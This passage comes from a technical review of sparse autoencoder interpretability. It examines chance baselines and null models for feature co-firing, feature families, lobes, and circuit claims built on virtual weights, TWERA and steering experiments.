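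Researchers can apply this test to pairs by comparing totals, such as the number of pairs with a lift above 2 among features with similar firing rates. They can't check whether the same pair co-fires in both models, because a feature in the trained model has no exact counterpart in a random one. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, it also keeps any word associations already in them, so the comparison tests only what the later layers add.

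### Replacing the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random. They first tested how well ordinary SAEs recover known concepts, using artificial data with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at a time. When the concepts had realistically uneven frequencies, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But one type, TopK, recovered only 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent. If every concept were equally likely to be recovered, an SAE that recovered 9% of them would recover both concepts in fewer than 1% of pairs.

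They then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. In some SAEs, they fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values. In others, they let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs.

| | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature at recognizing a concept | Score for editing facts |
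|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The "random" SAEs do score closer to the fully trained ones than one would hope, but they still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for recognizing concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts, even with only three training runs of each type.

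The random encoder is the most useful of these baselines for co-firing, because the encoder alone determines when a feature fires. A researcher who only wants to count co-firing pairs can draw random encoder directions and give each one a threshold that matches the firing rate of a real feature, without training a decoder.

Random directions may not fire independently, because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two random features each fire on 1% of tokens, and their encoder outputs are roughly normal. Their lift will be about 3.4 if the outputs have a correlation of 0.2, and about 0.2 if the correlation is −0.2. If many random pairs in a layer have a lift of at least 3, a lift of 3 between two trained features in that layer is weak evidence of a learned association.

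Training another SAE from a different random seed tests whether a finding recurs. Chen and colleagues compared training runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that TopK SAEs had fewer features with a close match in another run than SAEs trained with their own method. If a pair of features has no counterpart in a second dictionary, its co-firing may be real, but it describes one of several ways to divide up the activations.

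### Which findings these comparisons can overturn

Each comparison tests a different explanation for co-firing.

| Comparison | What it can overturn | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The claim that training produced groups of co-firing features | Whether the groups reflect real topics in the text |
| Random encoder | The claim that a lift or phi is high for this layer | Whether two particular concepts are related |
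| Another seed | The claim that a pair doesn't depend on one training run | Errors that training rewards every time |
| Another width | The claim that two features are mutually exclusive | Which width matches the model's own concepts |

These comparisons can change the explanation for co-firing, but the original count remains correct. If two features fire together on 1,000 tokens and a random network produces similar pairs, the trained network may not have needed to learn anything for that co-firing to appear.

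Absorption is the hardest problem for these methods because it removes the co-firing they would test. Retraining with another seed won't reliably reveal it, since the sparsity penalty favors absorption in every run. Changing the dictionary's width is more promising, because a narrow dictionary may have a general "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature to absorb it. A researcher could then count how often the narrow dictionary's S feature fires together with the wide dictionary's "short" feature.

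A probe is better still when labels are available, because its training doesn't penalize it for firing alongside a feature. Chanin and colleagues' S probe recognized words on which the S feature didn't fire. Without labels, similarity between feature directions can hint at absorption. In the toy model, full absorption gives B's feature a cosine similarity of 0.71 with A's, even though the two never fire together. For "short", the similarity to the S probe was only 0.12, so a researcher would have to look for small similarities and then confirm absorption by intervening on the model.

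## Feature families and lobes under different baselines

Two published groupings of features by co-firing, one into small families and one into large lobes, are described in enough detail to calculate what would be expected by chance.

### How O'Neill and colleagues build families

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of abstracts from about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole abstract, so co-firing is counted per abstract and repeated firings within a document aren't a problem.

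They kept only features whose activity a language model could predict well from a short description, then built families in six steps:

1. Count the abstracts on which each pair of features fires together.
2. Divide this count by the number of abstracts on which one of the two features fires.
3. Discard links with a value below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which joins the features by their strongest links without forming a loop.
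5. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. A feature that no arrow points to is a parent, and its family is everything the arrows lead to from there.
6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, then merge families that largely overlap.

One astronomy family covers machine learning and includes features for deep learning, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. The medians over all families are as follows.

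| Field | k | Features | Family size | Parent-child ratio | Co-firing inside vs. outside families | F1 of family description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 16 | 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 0.86 |
| Astronomy | 32 | 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 0.86 |
| Astronomy | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Computer science | 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.73 |
| Computer science | 32 | 6,144 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.33 | 0.73 |
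| Computer science | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 0.80 |

### Which links pass by chance

Step 2 gives each pair two possible values, and the larger is the overlap coefficient. If the two features fire independently, this coefficient averages the firing rate of the more common one, so a feature that fires on more than 10% of abstracts will pass the threshold with almost any partner. A feature that fires on 15% can pass even with features it fires together with less often than chance predicts.

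The same threshold is strict for less common parents. A parent that fires on 5% of abstracts needs a lift of 2 to keep a child, and one that fires on 0.5%, close to the average in these dictionaries, needs a lift of 20.

The spanning tree can make chance links look like a hierarchy. Suppose all the features fired independently and the densest fired on 12% of abstracts. Apart from sampling error, every other feature's strongest link would be to the densest one. The tree would be a star, with arrows running from the densest feature to thousands of rarer ones. Removing that feature and rebuilding the tree would put the next densest one in the center.

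The reported families can't all have arisen this way, because a star would contain nearly the whole dictionary, and the median family has only five to seven features. If no feature that passed the interpretability filter fires on more than 10% of abstracts, chance would produce very few links except to very rare features. A feature that fires on fewer than ten abstracts gets linked to any feature it fires with even once. Many of the links probably reflect real association, and the parents' firing rates would show how strong that association has to be.

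### The parent-child ratio

O'Neill and colleagues expect the children in a family to fire with the parent but rarely with each other. To measure this, they divide the average co-firing count of the parent and its children by the average count for pairs of children. If all the features are independent, the parent fires at rate p_p and each child fires at rate p_c, this ratio is

(N × p_p × p_c) / (N × p_c × p_c) = p_p / p_c

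So a parent that fires 11.75 times as often as its children has a ratio of 11.75 by chance, and one that fires 1.22 times as often has a ratio of 1.22. Because the arrows always run from common features to rarer ones, the chance value is always above 1. (Uneven rates among the children raise it slightly. The published formula could also mean that each child's co-firings with its siblings are added up instead of averaged. The chance value would then be three to five times lower at the median family sizes.)

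A perfect family has the same ratio as a set of unrelated features. Suppose a parent fires on 30,000 of 250,000 abstracts and each child fires on 3,000. In the perfect family below, the children fire only on abstracts where the parent fires, and independently of each other within those abstracts.

| | Unrelated features | Perfect family |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts shared by parent and child | 360 | 3,000 |
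| Abstracts shared by two children | 36 | 300 |
| Parent-child ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the child's firings that include the parent | 12% | 100% |
| Lift of parent and child | 1 | 8.3 |

Both sets pass the threshold of 0.1. The ratio doesn't distinguish them because nesting raises both counts by the same factor. Dividing the ratio by p_p / p_c gives the lift between parent and child divided by the lift between two children, which is 1 in both columns. A corrected value above 1 would mean that the children overlap less than their shared parent implies, as mutually exclusive subtopics should, but it would not show whether the parent contains the children.

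The uncorrected ratio is also only weakly related to how well a description fits the family, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

The ratio of co-firing inside families to co-firing outside them is likely to exceed 1 even in randomized data, because the method selects families for their high co-firing values. A similar ratio that accounts for activation strength has medians of only 0.89 and 1.07 for the two smaller computer science dictionaries, so by that measure their families are hardly clustered.

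### Evidence that doesn't depend on the counts

The prediction scores are better evidence. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family, based on the descriptions of its features, and then predicted which abstracts would activate the family. The median F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.73 and 0.86. Firing rates alone cannot explain these scores, because GPT-4o had to make its predictions from the text of the abstracts.

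The score of 0.86 still needs a baseline. A description that listed six unrelated topics might also predict well, especially since every feature had already passed a predictability test. Scoring random groups with the same sizes and firing rates would show how much of the 0.86 comes from shared meaning. O'Neill and colleagues report that the low-scoring families appear mostly spurious. Between 23% and 41% of features, depending on the dictionary, belong to a family that scores at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation.

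The families could also be used to steer a search engine. The researchers turned all the features of a family up or down in a query, and a language model tried to identify the change from the new results. It did about as well as it did with single features. Turning families down worked better than rewriting the query in words, but turning them up did not.

### A null model for families

The most direct test is to randomize the activation matrix with its row and column totals fixed and rerun all six steps on each copy. With k = 16, the astronomy matrix has about 4.3 million firings, so 1,000 copies would take about a quarter of an hour at the speeds assumed earlier. Firing rates would be enough to explain the real families if the copies contained families as numerous and as small. If the copies had only a few star-shaped families around dense features, the real families would reflect association.

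Association alone doesn't establish a hierarchy. To test for one, it would be better to compare each parent with equally common features from the same area of research than to shuffle within topics, which can hide a parent that coincides with its topic. If the parent covers 80% of a child's firings and the comparison features cover 15%, the child is nested in that parent specifically. If they all cover about 80%, the family is a set of features from one research area, and its parent is interchangeable with others. Low coverage wouldn't rule out a hierarchy among the underlying concepts, because absorption can keep the parent from firing where the child does.

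### Stricter tests of hierarchy

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) corrects for the parent's firing rate when looking for hierarchies. It also uses SAEs trained on text embeddings, with up to 131,072 features. To count as parent and child, two features must fire together on at least 100 texts with a lift of at least 5, and the child may cover no more than half of the parent's firings. The parent must also cover at least 70% of the child's firings, judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Using the lower end makes small samples count for less. For example, it is 82.6% for 90 out of 100 and 88.0% for 900 out of 1,000.

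The lift requirement excludes any parent that fires on more than 20% of texts. For the remaining parents, an independent pair has a probability below one in 10⁵⁰ of passing, so chance can't explain any of the 114,762 pairs Peng and colleagues found. They note that they didn't adjust for testing many pairs, but with thresholds this strict, the adjustment would make no difference.

They also warn that texts may be duplicated or dependent, which matters more. Their food hierarchy includes a feature whose example texts all repeat "Percent Daily Values are based on a 2,000 calorie diet". A hundred co-firings on such texts may amount to one observation. Removing near-duplicates before counting would show how many of the pairs depend on repeated text.

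Even a large lift doesn't guarantee shared meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet is active every time any of many specific features fires. The paper attributes this to how often the feature fires. But by chance it would be active for only 20% of those firings, so these pairs have a lift of 5, just enough to meet Peng and colleagues' requirement. The SAE's design may build in this overlap, because a Tree SAE assigns parents during training and sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive.

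In another example, a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "weekdays", covers a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is only weakly active on the political words, so a higher firing threshold would probably separate the two.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a test that doesn't use co-firing. They train a probe to detect the child's concept and check whether the parent's and child's directions are both among the five most similar to the probe's. With about 24,000 features, a parent chosen at random would pass roughly once in 5,000 attempts.

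Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compare six types of SAE trained on images and report random baselines for several of their measures. The average similarity between two random features is about 0.6 in one image model, CLIP, and about 0.03 in another, DINOv2. A score of 0.6 for the children of one parent would therefore be no higher than chance in CLIP.

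The paper reports how often a parent fires together with at least one of its children, but it gives no chance baseline for that rate. In its standard TopK SAE, the average firing rate is about 1% and a parent has 13.4 children on average. If the children fired independently at that rate, at least one would be active 13% of the time. For an SAE trained with several values of k at once, which has 4.5 children per parent, the chance rate is about 5%. Yet parents in that SAE fired with a child more often than parents in the standard SAE did, so correcting for chance would strengthen the finding.

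*HiPACE* (2026) chooses its measure of parent-child structure on one set of data, then tests it on held-out data against feature families with randomized siblings. This prevents researchers from picking the measure that happens to make their own families look best.

### How the lobes were tested

Li and colleagues built their lobes from 50,000 documents, using at most four 256-token blocks from each. They scored every pair of features with each of their five measures, then applied spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. With two lobes, the features divided into one group for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three, the English group split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers.

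The main question was whether features that fire together also have similar directions in the model's activation space. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways, with these results for the lobes based on phi:

- They clustered the features again by the similarity of their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly permuted labels.
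- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

Neither test changes the co-firing counts. The tests can show that the lobes match the geometry, which was the question, but not that features in a lobe fire together more often than expected from their frequencies or topics. The evidence therefore supports the paper's conclusion that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke" only as a claim about their match with geometry.

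The number of standard deviations also doesn't measure how close the match is. With two equal lobes and 16,000 features, two groupings that agreed on 64% of the features, compared with 50% for random labels, would be about 954 standard deviations from chance.

Frequency could account for part of the match. In a related SAE from the same layer, Li and colleagues found that features' directions vary with how often they fire. Groups based only on firing rates might therefore be predictable from directions, and would then beat both null models.

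The paper comes closer to a baseline for co-firing when it compares phi for pairs of features with similar directions and for random pairs. Phi is higher for the similar pairs, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0. But the random pairs aren't matched for firing rate or topic, so differences in either could also explain the higher phi.

### Topic alone can produce lobes

Suppose 20% of blocks are code. Each code feature fires in half of the code blocks and 5% of the others, while each prose feature fires in 5% of the code blocks and half of the others. Within each type of block, all the features fire independently.

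| Pair | Phi over all blocks | Phi within code or within prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two code features | 0.27 | 0 |
| Two prose features | 0.13 | 0 |
| One of each | −0.19 | 0 |

Clustering by phi would split these features perfectly into a code lobe and a prose lobe, but the type of text would explain all of the co-firing, as with the code pair.

The real lobes do correspond to document types. Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which of the three lobes had the largest share of its features firing in each block. The code lobe usually had the largest share in code and mathematics, and the other two usually did in the kinds of text described above.

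Three null models would separate the possible explanations.

| Null model | If the randomized result is as strong as the real one | If the real result is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize the block matrix with both sets of totals fixed | Firing rates and the number of features per block explain the lobes | Features in a lobe are associated |
| Shuffle each feature's firings among blocks of the same document type | The lobes are document types | Something narrower than document type also links the features |
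| Permute lobe labels among features with similar firing rates and document types | Directions reflect only frequency and document type | Directions also reflect finer patterns of co-firing |

The code lobe would almost certainly pass the fixed-fixed test, since it appeared with all five scores and matches a recognizable kind of text. The result of the within-type shuffle is harder to predict, but the shuffle would be easy to run because the corpus labels every document by type.

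A further test could adapt the comparison of adjacent chunks in *Beyond Token Scale*. A researcher would compare how often two features fire in the same block with how often one fires in a block and the other fires in the next block of the same document. If the two rates are similar, the document's general subject is enough to explain why the features fire together. If the same-block rate is much higher, the features respond to something more local.

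### Modules and motifs in other work

A score that corrects for frequency, such as pointwise mutual information (PMI), still needs a null model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) links features by PMI in models trained on single-cell gene activity, then divides them into modules with the Leiden algorithm, a common network-clustering method. In one model, this gives 141 modules, which cover 96.0–99.5% of the active features in each layer.

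The algorithm assigns every feature to some group, even in a random network, so high coverage isn't evidence of modular structure. PMI also favors rare pairs. The modules' biological themes, such as immune signaling and DNA replication, are more persuasive because they come from outside the co-firing data. Running the same clustering on randomized matrices and looking for themes would show how often such themes appear by chance.

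Sometimes a paper's results table already includes the baseline. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* represents each feature as a network of the words that occur near its firings, then sorts 2,048 features into ten clusters. It scores the clusters by purity, the share of features whose type, such as punctuation or letters, matches the most common type in their cluster. Clustering by word networks gives a purity of 0.760, and the baseline, clustering by the features' directions, gives 0.754.

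Symbols seem to be the dominant type in every cluster based on directions. If so, their score of 0.754 is the share of all features that are symbol features, and putting every feature into one cluster would score the same. The networks improve on 0.754 by less than one percentage point. A plain count of the words near each feature's firings, which ignores how the words occur together, scores 0.854.

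## Circuit claims that rest on co-activation

Calling a group of features a circuit, rather than a family or lobe, implies that some of them cause others to fire. Co-firing is poor evidence for that, just as co-occurrence is poor evidence that two species interact. A model's weights provide further evidence, because they determine how strongly one feature can affect another. But many of those weights never matter on real text, so researchers use co-firing to pick out the ones that do. The resulting circuit therefore depends on how they correct for the co-firing expected by chance.

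### Virtual weights and interference

Each layer of a language model reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. A feature in an early layer adds its decoder direction to this vector. A feature in a later layer fires if the vector points far enough along its encoder direction. The virtual weight from a source feature i to a target feature j is the dot product of the two directions:

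V_ij = (decoder direction of i) · (encoder direction of j)

When feature i has the value a_i on a token, it directly adds a_i × V_ij to feature j's input on that token. Feature i can also influence j indirectly, through other features or through attention, which carries information between tokens.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculated virtual weights for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. For these transcoders, V_ij uses the sum of the source feature's decoder directions for all the layers between source and target.

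A model with more features than dimensions can't keep all the features' directions perpendicular, so nearly every pair gets some virtual weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the accidental connections interference weights. Some will be large because there are so many pairs. With 16,384 random directions in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B, there are 268 million pairs. Their typical cosine similarity would be about 0.02, but the highest would be about 0.12, the same as between the "short" feature and the S probe, where the connection was real. So the size of a weight can't distinguish real connections from accidental ones.

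Weights between features that never fire together can be especially large. Olah and colleagues trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, where only one set could be active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a negative weight does no harm if the target is always inactive when the source fires.

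Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused weights in an 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features that were active on addition problems and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that never co-fired.

Zero co-firings would be unremarkable for most unrelated pairs. The largest dictionary for this model has 10 million features and an average L0 of 88, so two independent features with average firing rates would co-fire about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens. But the source feature would fire about 1,300 times. If it has a large positive weight to the target and the target never fires with it, the weight probably doesn't have the effect its size suggests.

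### Weighting connections by co-firing

To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features fire together. Their simpler score, expected residual attribution (ERA), starts from the source's contribution a_i × V_ij. It counts this contribution only on tokens where the target fires, then averages over all tokens. With E[ ] for an average over tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) equal to 1 when the target fires and 0 otherwise,

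ERA = V_ij × E[a_i × 1(a_j > 0)]

Weak firings often have unclear meanings, so the second score gives more weight to tokens where the target fires strongly. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

ERA and TWERA are both zero if the features never co-fire, however large the virtual weight is. If every feature's value were either 0 or 1, ERA would be the virtual weight times the co-firing rate, and TWERA would be the virtual weight times the conditional probability that the source fires when the target does.

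TWERA therefore has the same weakness as conditional probability. If the features are independent, E[a_i a_j] equals E[a_i] × E[a_j], and the score becomes

TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i]

A source that fires often and strongly gets a high score from any target to which it has a sizable weight, even without any association. Dividing by E[a_i] as well removes this effect:

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / (E[a_i] × E[a_j])

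The fraction is lift, with activation values in place of counts, so independent features score exactly V_ij. But this version also brings back lift's problem with rare features. A third option is to subtract the source's average instead of dividing by it:

V_ij × (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j] − E[a_i])

This measures how much more the source contributes when the target fires than it does on average.

The table below compares the three scores for a target that fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. All the features have a value of 1 when they fire.

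| Source | V_ij | Tokens where source fires | Tokens shared with target | TWERA | Lift version | Difference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, unrelated | 0.5 | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rare, associated | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.025 | 250 | 0.025 |
| Rare, one coincidence | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 0.0005 | 25 | 0.0005 |
| Frequent partner, small weight | 0.05 | 10,000 | 900 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 0.0445 |
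| Possible inhibitor | −0.5 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

TWERA ranks the dense, unrelated source first. That is correct as a measure of total input, since the source adds 0.1 on average when the target fires. But the source adds the same amount on other tokens, so it doesn't explain why the target fires on some tokens and not others. The lift version ranks the rare, associated source first, but it also ranks a single coincidence above a partner that is present for 90% of the target's firings. The difference version avoids both problems here, although among associated sources it still favors common ones.

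### When co-firing dominates the ranking

The frequent partner in the table outranks the rare, associated source on TWERA, although its virtual weight is only a tenth as large. Ameisen and colleagues also find that many extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA values. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on co-firing and does more than remove large interference weights.

This affects how to judge the main example, a feature that makes the model say the name of a game. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it were hard to interpret or had no clear connection to games. Ranking by TWERA gave many more connections that made sense, and kept sensible ones such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. However, features that fire together with a game feature will often be about games whatever their virtual weights are. One could check for this by shuffling the virtual weights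 among pairs with similar co-firing and seeing whether the top-ranked connections make as much sense. If they do, the ranking reflects shared topics more than connections in the model.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task is another way to reduce interference. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, then read the virtual weights without a co-firing correction. Most connections were interpretable. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers that end in 5. This evidence is more persuasive than the game example because researchers can check a feature's role in addition against every possible problem.

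Inhibition is a harder problem because a source that completely suppresses a target never co-fires with it, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which affects circuits they consider important. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and examining features that were active in at least one set.

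The difference version gives the possible inhibitor in the table a positive score because the target fires only when the source's negative input is absent. But it would give the same score to a harmless negative weight between two features that never co-fire for some other reason, as in the toy network with two sets. Telling these cases apart requires removing the source and checking whether the target starts to fire.

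### Measuring what each weight does

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested weights by their effects on a model's predictions. They used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder with 4,096 features. Writing out every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million weights. They measured two properties of these weights:

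- **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight.
- **Helpfulness** is the average increase in the model's loss, or prediction error, when the weight is removed. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

For a weight w from a source with value s to an output token with predicted probability p,

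effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)]

This formula contains a softer form of co-firing, because the weight matters only if the source is active where the model's prediction of the output token is uncertain. As with ERA, a frequent source can score high without any association, which is reasonable for a measure of total effect.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the model rarely gives "utions" much probability there. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The harm to predictions is better evidence of interference than a lack of co-firing,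 because Turner and colleagues measured it directly.

Large weights can still be helpful, as they were for a Chinese-text feature whose largest weights were to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, some of the most harmful weights were among the more effective ones. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness.

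Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most of the weights are therefore unnecessary, but the remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the model's original number of parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Excluding weights with no measured effect, the share was about 55%, not far above the 50% that random signs would give. However, total helpfulness was about 13 times total harm. Filtering by effectiveness can find important connections, but it doesn't reduce even this small model to a circuit that anyone could read in full.

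Turner and colleagues also found a way to include inhibition when scoring weights into transcoder features. They recalculate the target feature's value as if the weight were absent, so the score includes cases where the weight kept the target from firing. For example, one feature fires mainly on line breaks in computer code. Attention gives it similar input on line breaks and on other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens usually keep it from firing on them. These negative weights were among the feature's most effective, though a score based on co-firing would largely miss them.

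### Modules from a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, build groups of features from co-firing without using virtual weights. They work mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs of 16,384 features per layer:

1. Run a prompt through the model and keep each feature that is among the five strongest in its layer on at least one token.
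2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their values have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus.
4. Treat each connected group of the remaining features as a component.

A typical prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". It has about 32 tokens, only one of which is "China". Two features that each fire once, both on "China", have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever their activation values. If they fire on different tokens, the correlation is about −0.03. A link may therefore show only that both features fired on the same token.

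Features that fire more than once have a similar problem, because one large value can dominate the correlation. Suppose two features both have a value of 10 on "China", and each has a value of 1 on three other tokens where the other doesn't fire. They share only one of their four tokens and their phi is 0.14, but their correlation is 0.97.

If every selected feature fired only once, the method would just reconstruct the prompt's tokens. Each token would have five features in each of the model's 26 layers, and these 130 features would form one component with no links to other tokens' features. The result would be 32 components, one for each token, even if no feature influenced another. Real features are less regular, but the third step makes the problem worse. A feature that fires on at most 1% of tokens would fire at most 0.3 times on average in a random passage of this length, so many of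 the remaining features probably fire on just one or two tokens.

Deng and colleagues found that their components were consistent across prompts. For example, the main China component was identical for questions about China's capital and currency. That rules out some accidents of wording, but both prompts name China once, so a component made up of features that respond to "China" would also appear in both. A stronger test would calculate the correlations over many documents in which China appears several times in different contexts.

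Even a reliable correlation between features in adjacent layers may not reflect a new step in the computation. The residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so two SAEs can detect the same information. Ameisen and colleagues saw similar repetition in transcoders trained separately on each layer. When the model completed an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, one path consisted of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Their cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer.

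### What ablation and steering add

Deng and colleagues also tested whether their components affect the model's answers. They set one component's features to zero and amplified another's, using questions worded differently from the prompts that produced the components. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component, the model answered "English" to a question about China's main language. They counted steering as successful when the model gave the answer for the new country, word or relation. The average success rates were as follows.

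| Task | Change the country or word | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B. Random features would be very unlikely to produce Nigeria's language when steered, so this is good evidence that these components carry information about particular countries and relations. The evidence is much weaker for verbs. When Deng and colleagues changed only the relation, steering never produced a correct synonym, antonym or past tense.

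The successes don't show that the links within a component are real. A group of all the sparse features that fire on "Nigeria" would also carry information about Nigeria, and amplifying it might work just as well. Shilov and colleagues' deletion of six neurons doesn't show that the links between those neurons are real either.

For country facts, Deng and colleagues repeated the steering with only the feature whose removal had the largest effect. This succeeded in 83% of cases for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. The full components did better by 10 to 15 percentage points, so using several features helps somewhat. This comparison does not test whether the benefit depends on choosing features that fire together.

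Other choices also favored the components. Deng and colleagues selected components by hand, partly based on the effects of removing them, and chose the steering strength with the highest success rate. For changing the country, success was 96% at a strength of 0.10, but 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. Choosing one strength for hundreds of tests probably didn't inflate the average much, but the method needs careful tuning.

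Deng and colleagues also checked for side effects. Removing country-fact components left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Removing verb components reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. The country components are therefore quite specific, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effects of removing them.

### Control groups for co-firing claims

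Testing whether co-firing itself identifies useful groups requires comparing each component with other groups of the same size.

| Control group | What it means if the control works equally well |
|---|---|
| Random features from the same layers, with similar firing rates and values on the prompt | The effect comes from how much activity the intervention changes |
| Other sparse features that fire on the same token | The shared token explains the component, not the correlation |
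| Features with the largest individual effects, chosen without regard to co-firing | Grouping by co-firing adds nothing to choosing strong features |

The researcher should select and tune the control groups in the same way as the components. If someone tries 20 components and keeps the best three, the fair comparison is with the best three of 20 control groups. Otherwise the components have an advantage even if co-firing is irrelevant.

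To test a link from a source feature to a target feature, a researcher can remove the source and compare the change in the target with the change in other features that co-fire with the source equally often but have virtual weights close to zero. If the target and the other features all change by the same amount, the virtual weight doesn't explain the effect.

Some interventions are almost certain to confirm a direct link. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when they hold attention fixed, removing a source nearly always changes its direct targets as predicted, because they calculated the prediction from the same weights. Indirect effects are a more informative test. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then removing A should also reduce C. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in their circuit diagrams and compared the changes in later features with the predicted influence. The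 rank correlation was 0.72, which supports the diagrams as a guide to the model's behavior, though direct effects may account for part of the agreement.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* shows how to build matched controls for steering experiments. It predicts how cleanly each feature will steer, then compares the best-ranked features, the worst-ranked features and a random group on new text. The three groups are matched on predicted effect on the output, so a feature can't look clean just because it barely changes the output. The actual effects didn't always match, however. In the small model Pythia-70M, the average effect was 37.6 for the best-ranked features and 32.9 for the worst-ranked ones, so researchers should check that the groups are still matched after the intervention.

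The study also tests whether its conditional co-firing rates can predict side effects, using entropy to measure how evenly each feature's rates are spread across the other features. Co-firing statistics alone predicted little. The rank correlations with two measured outcomes were:

| Model | Consistency of the steering effect | Number of other features changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.20 |
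| Pythia-70M | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.07 | 0.11 |

In GPT-2 small, the geometry of the features' directions did much better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.51.

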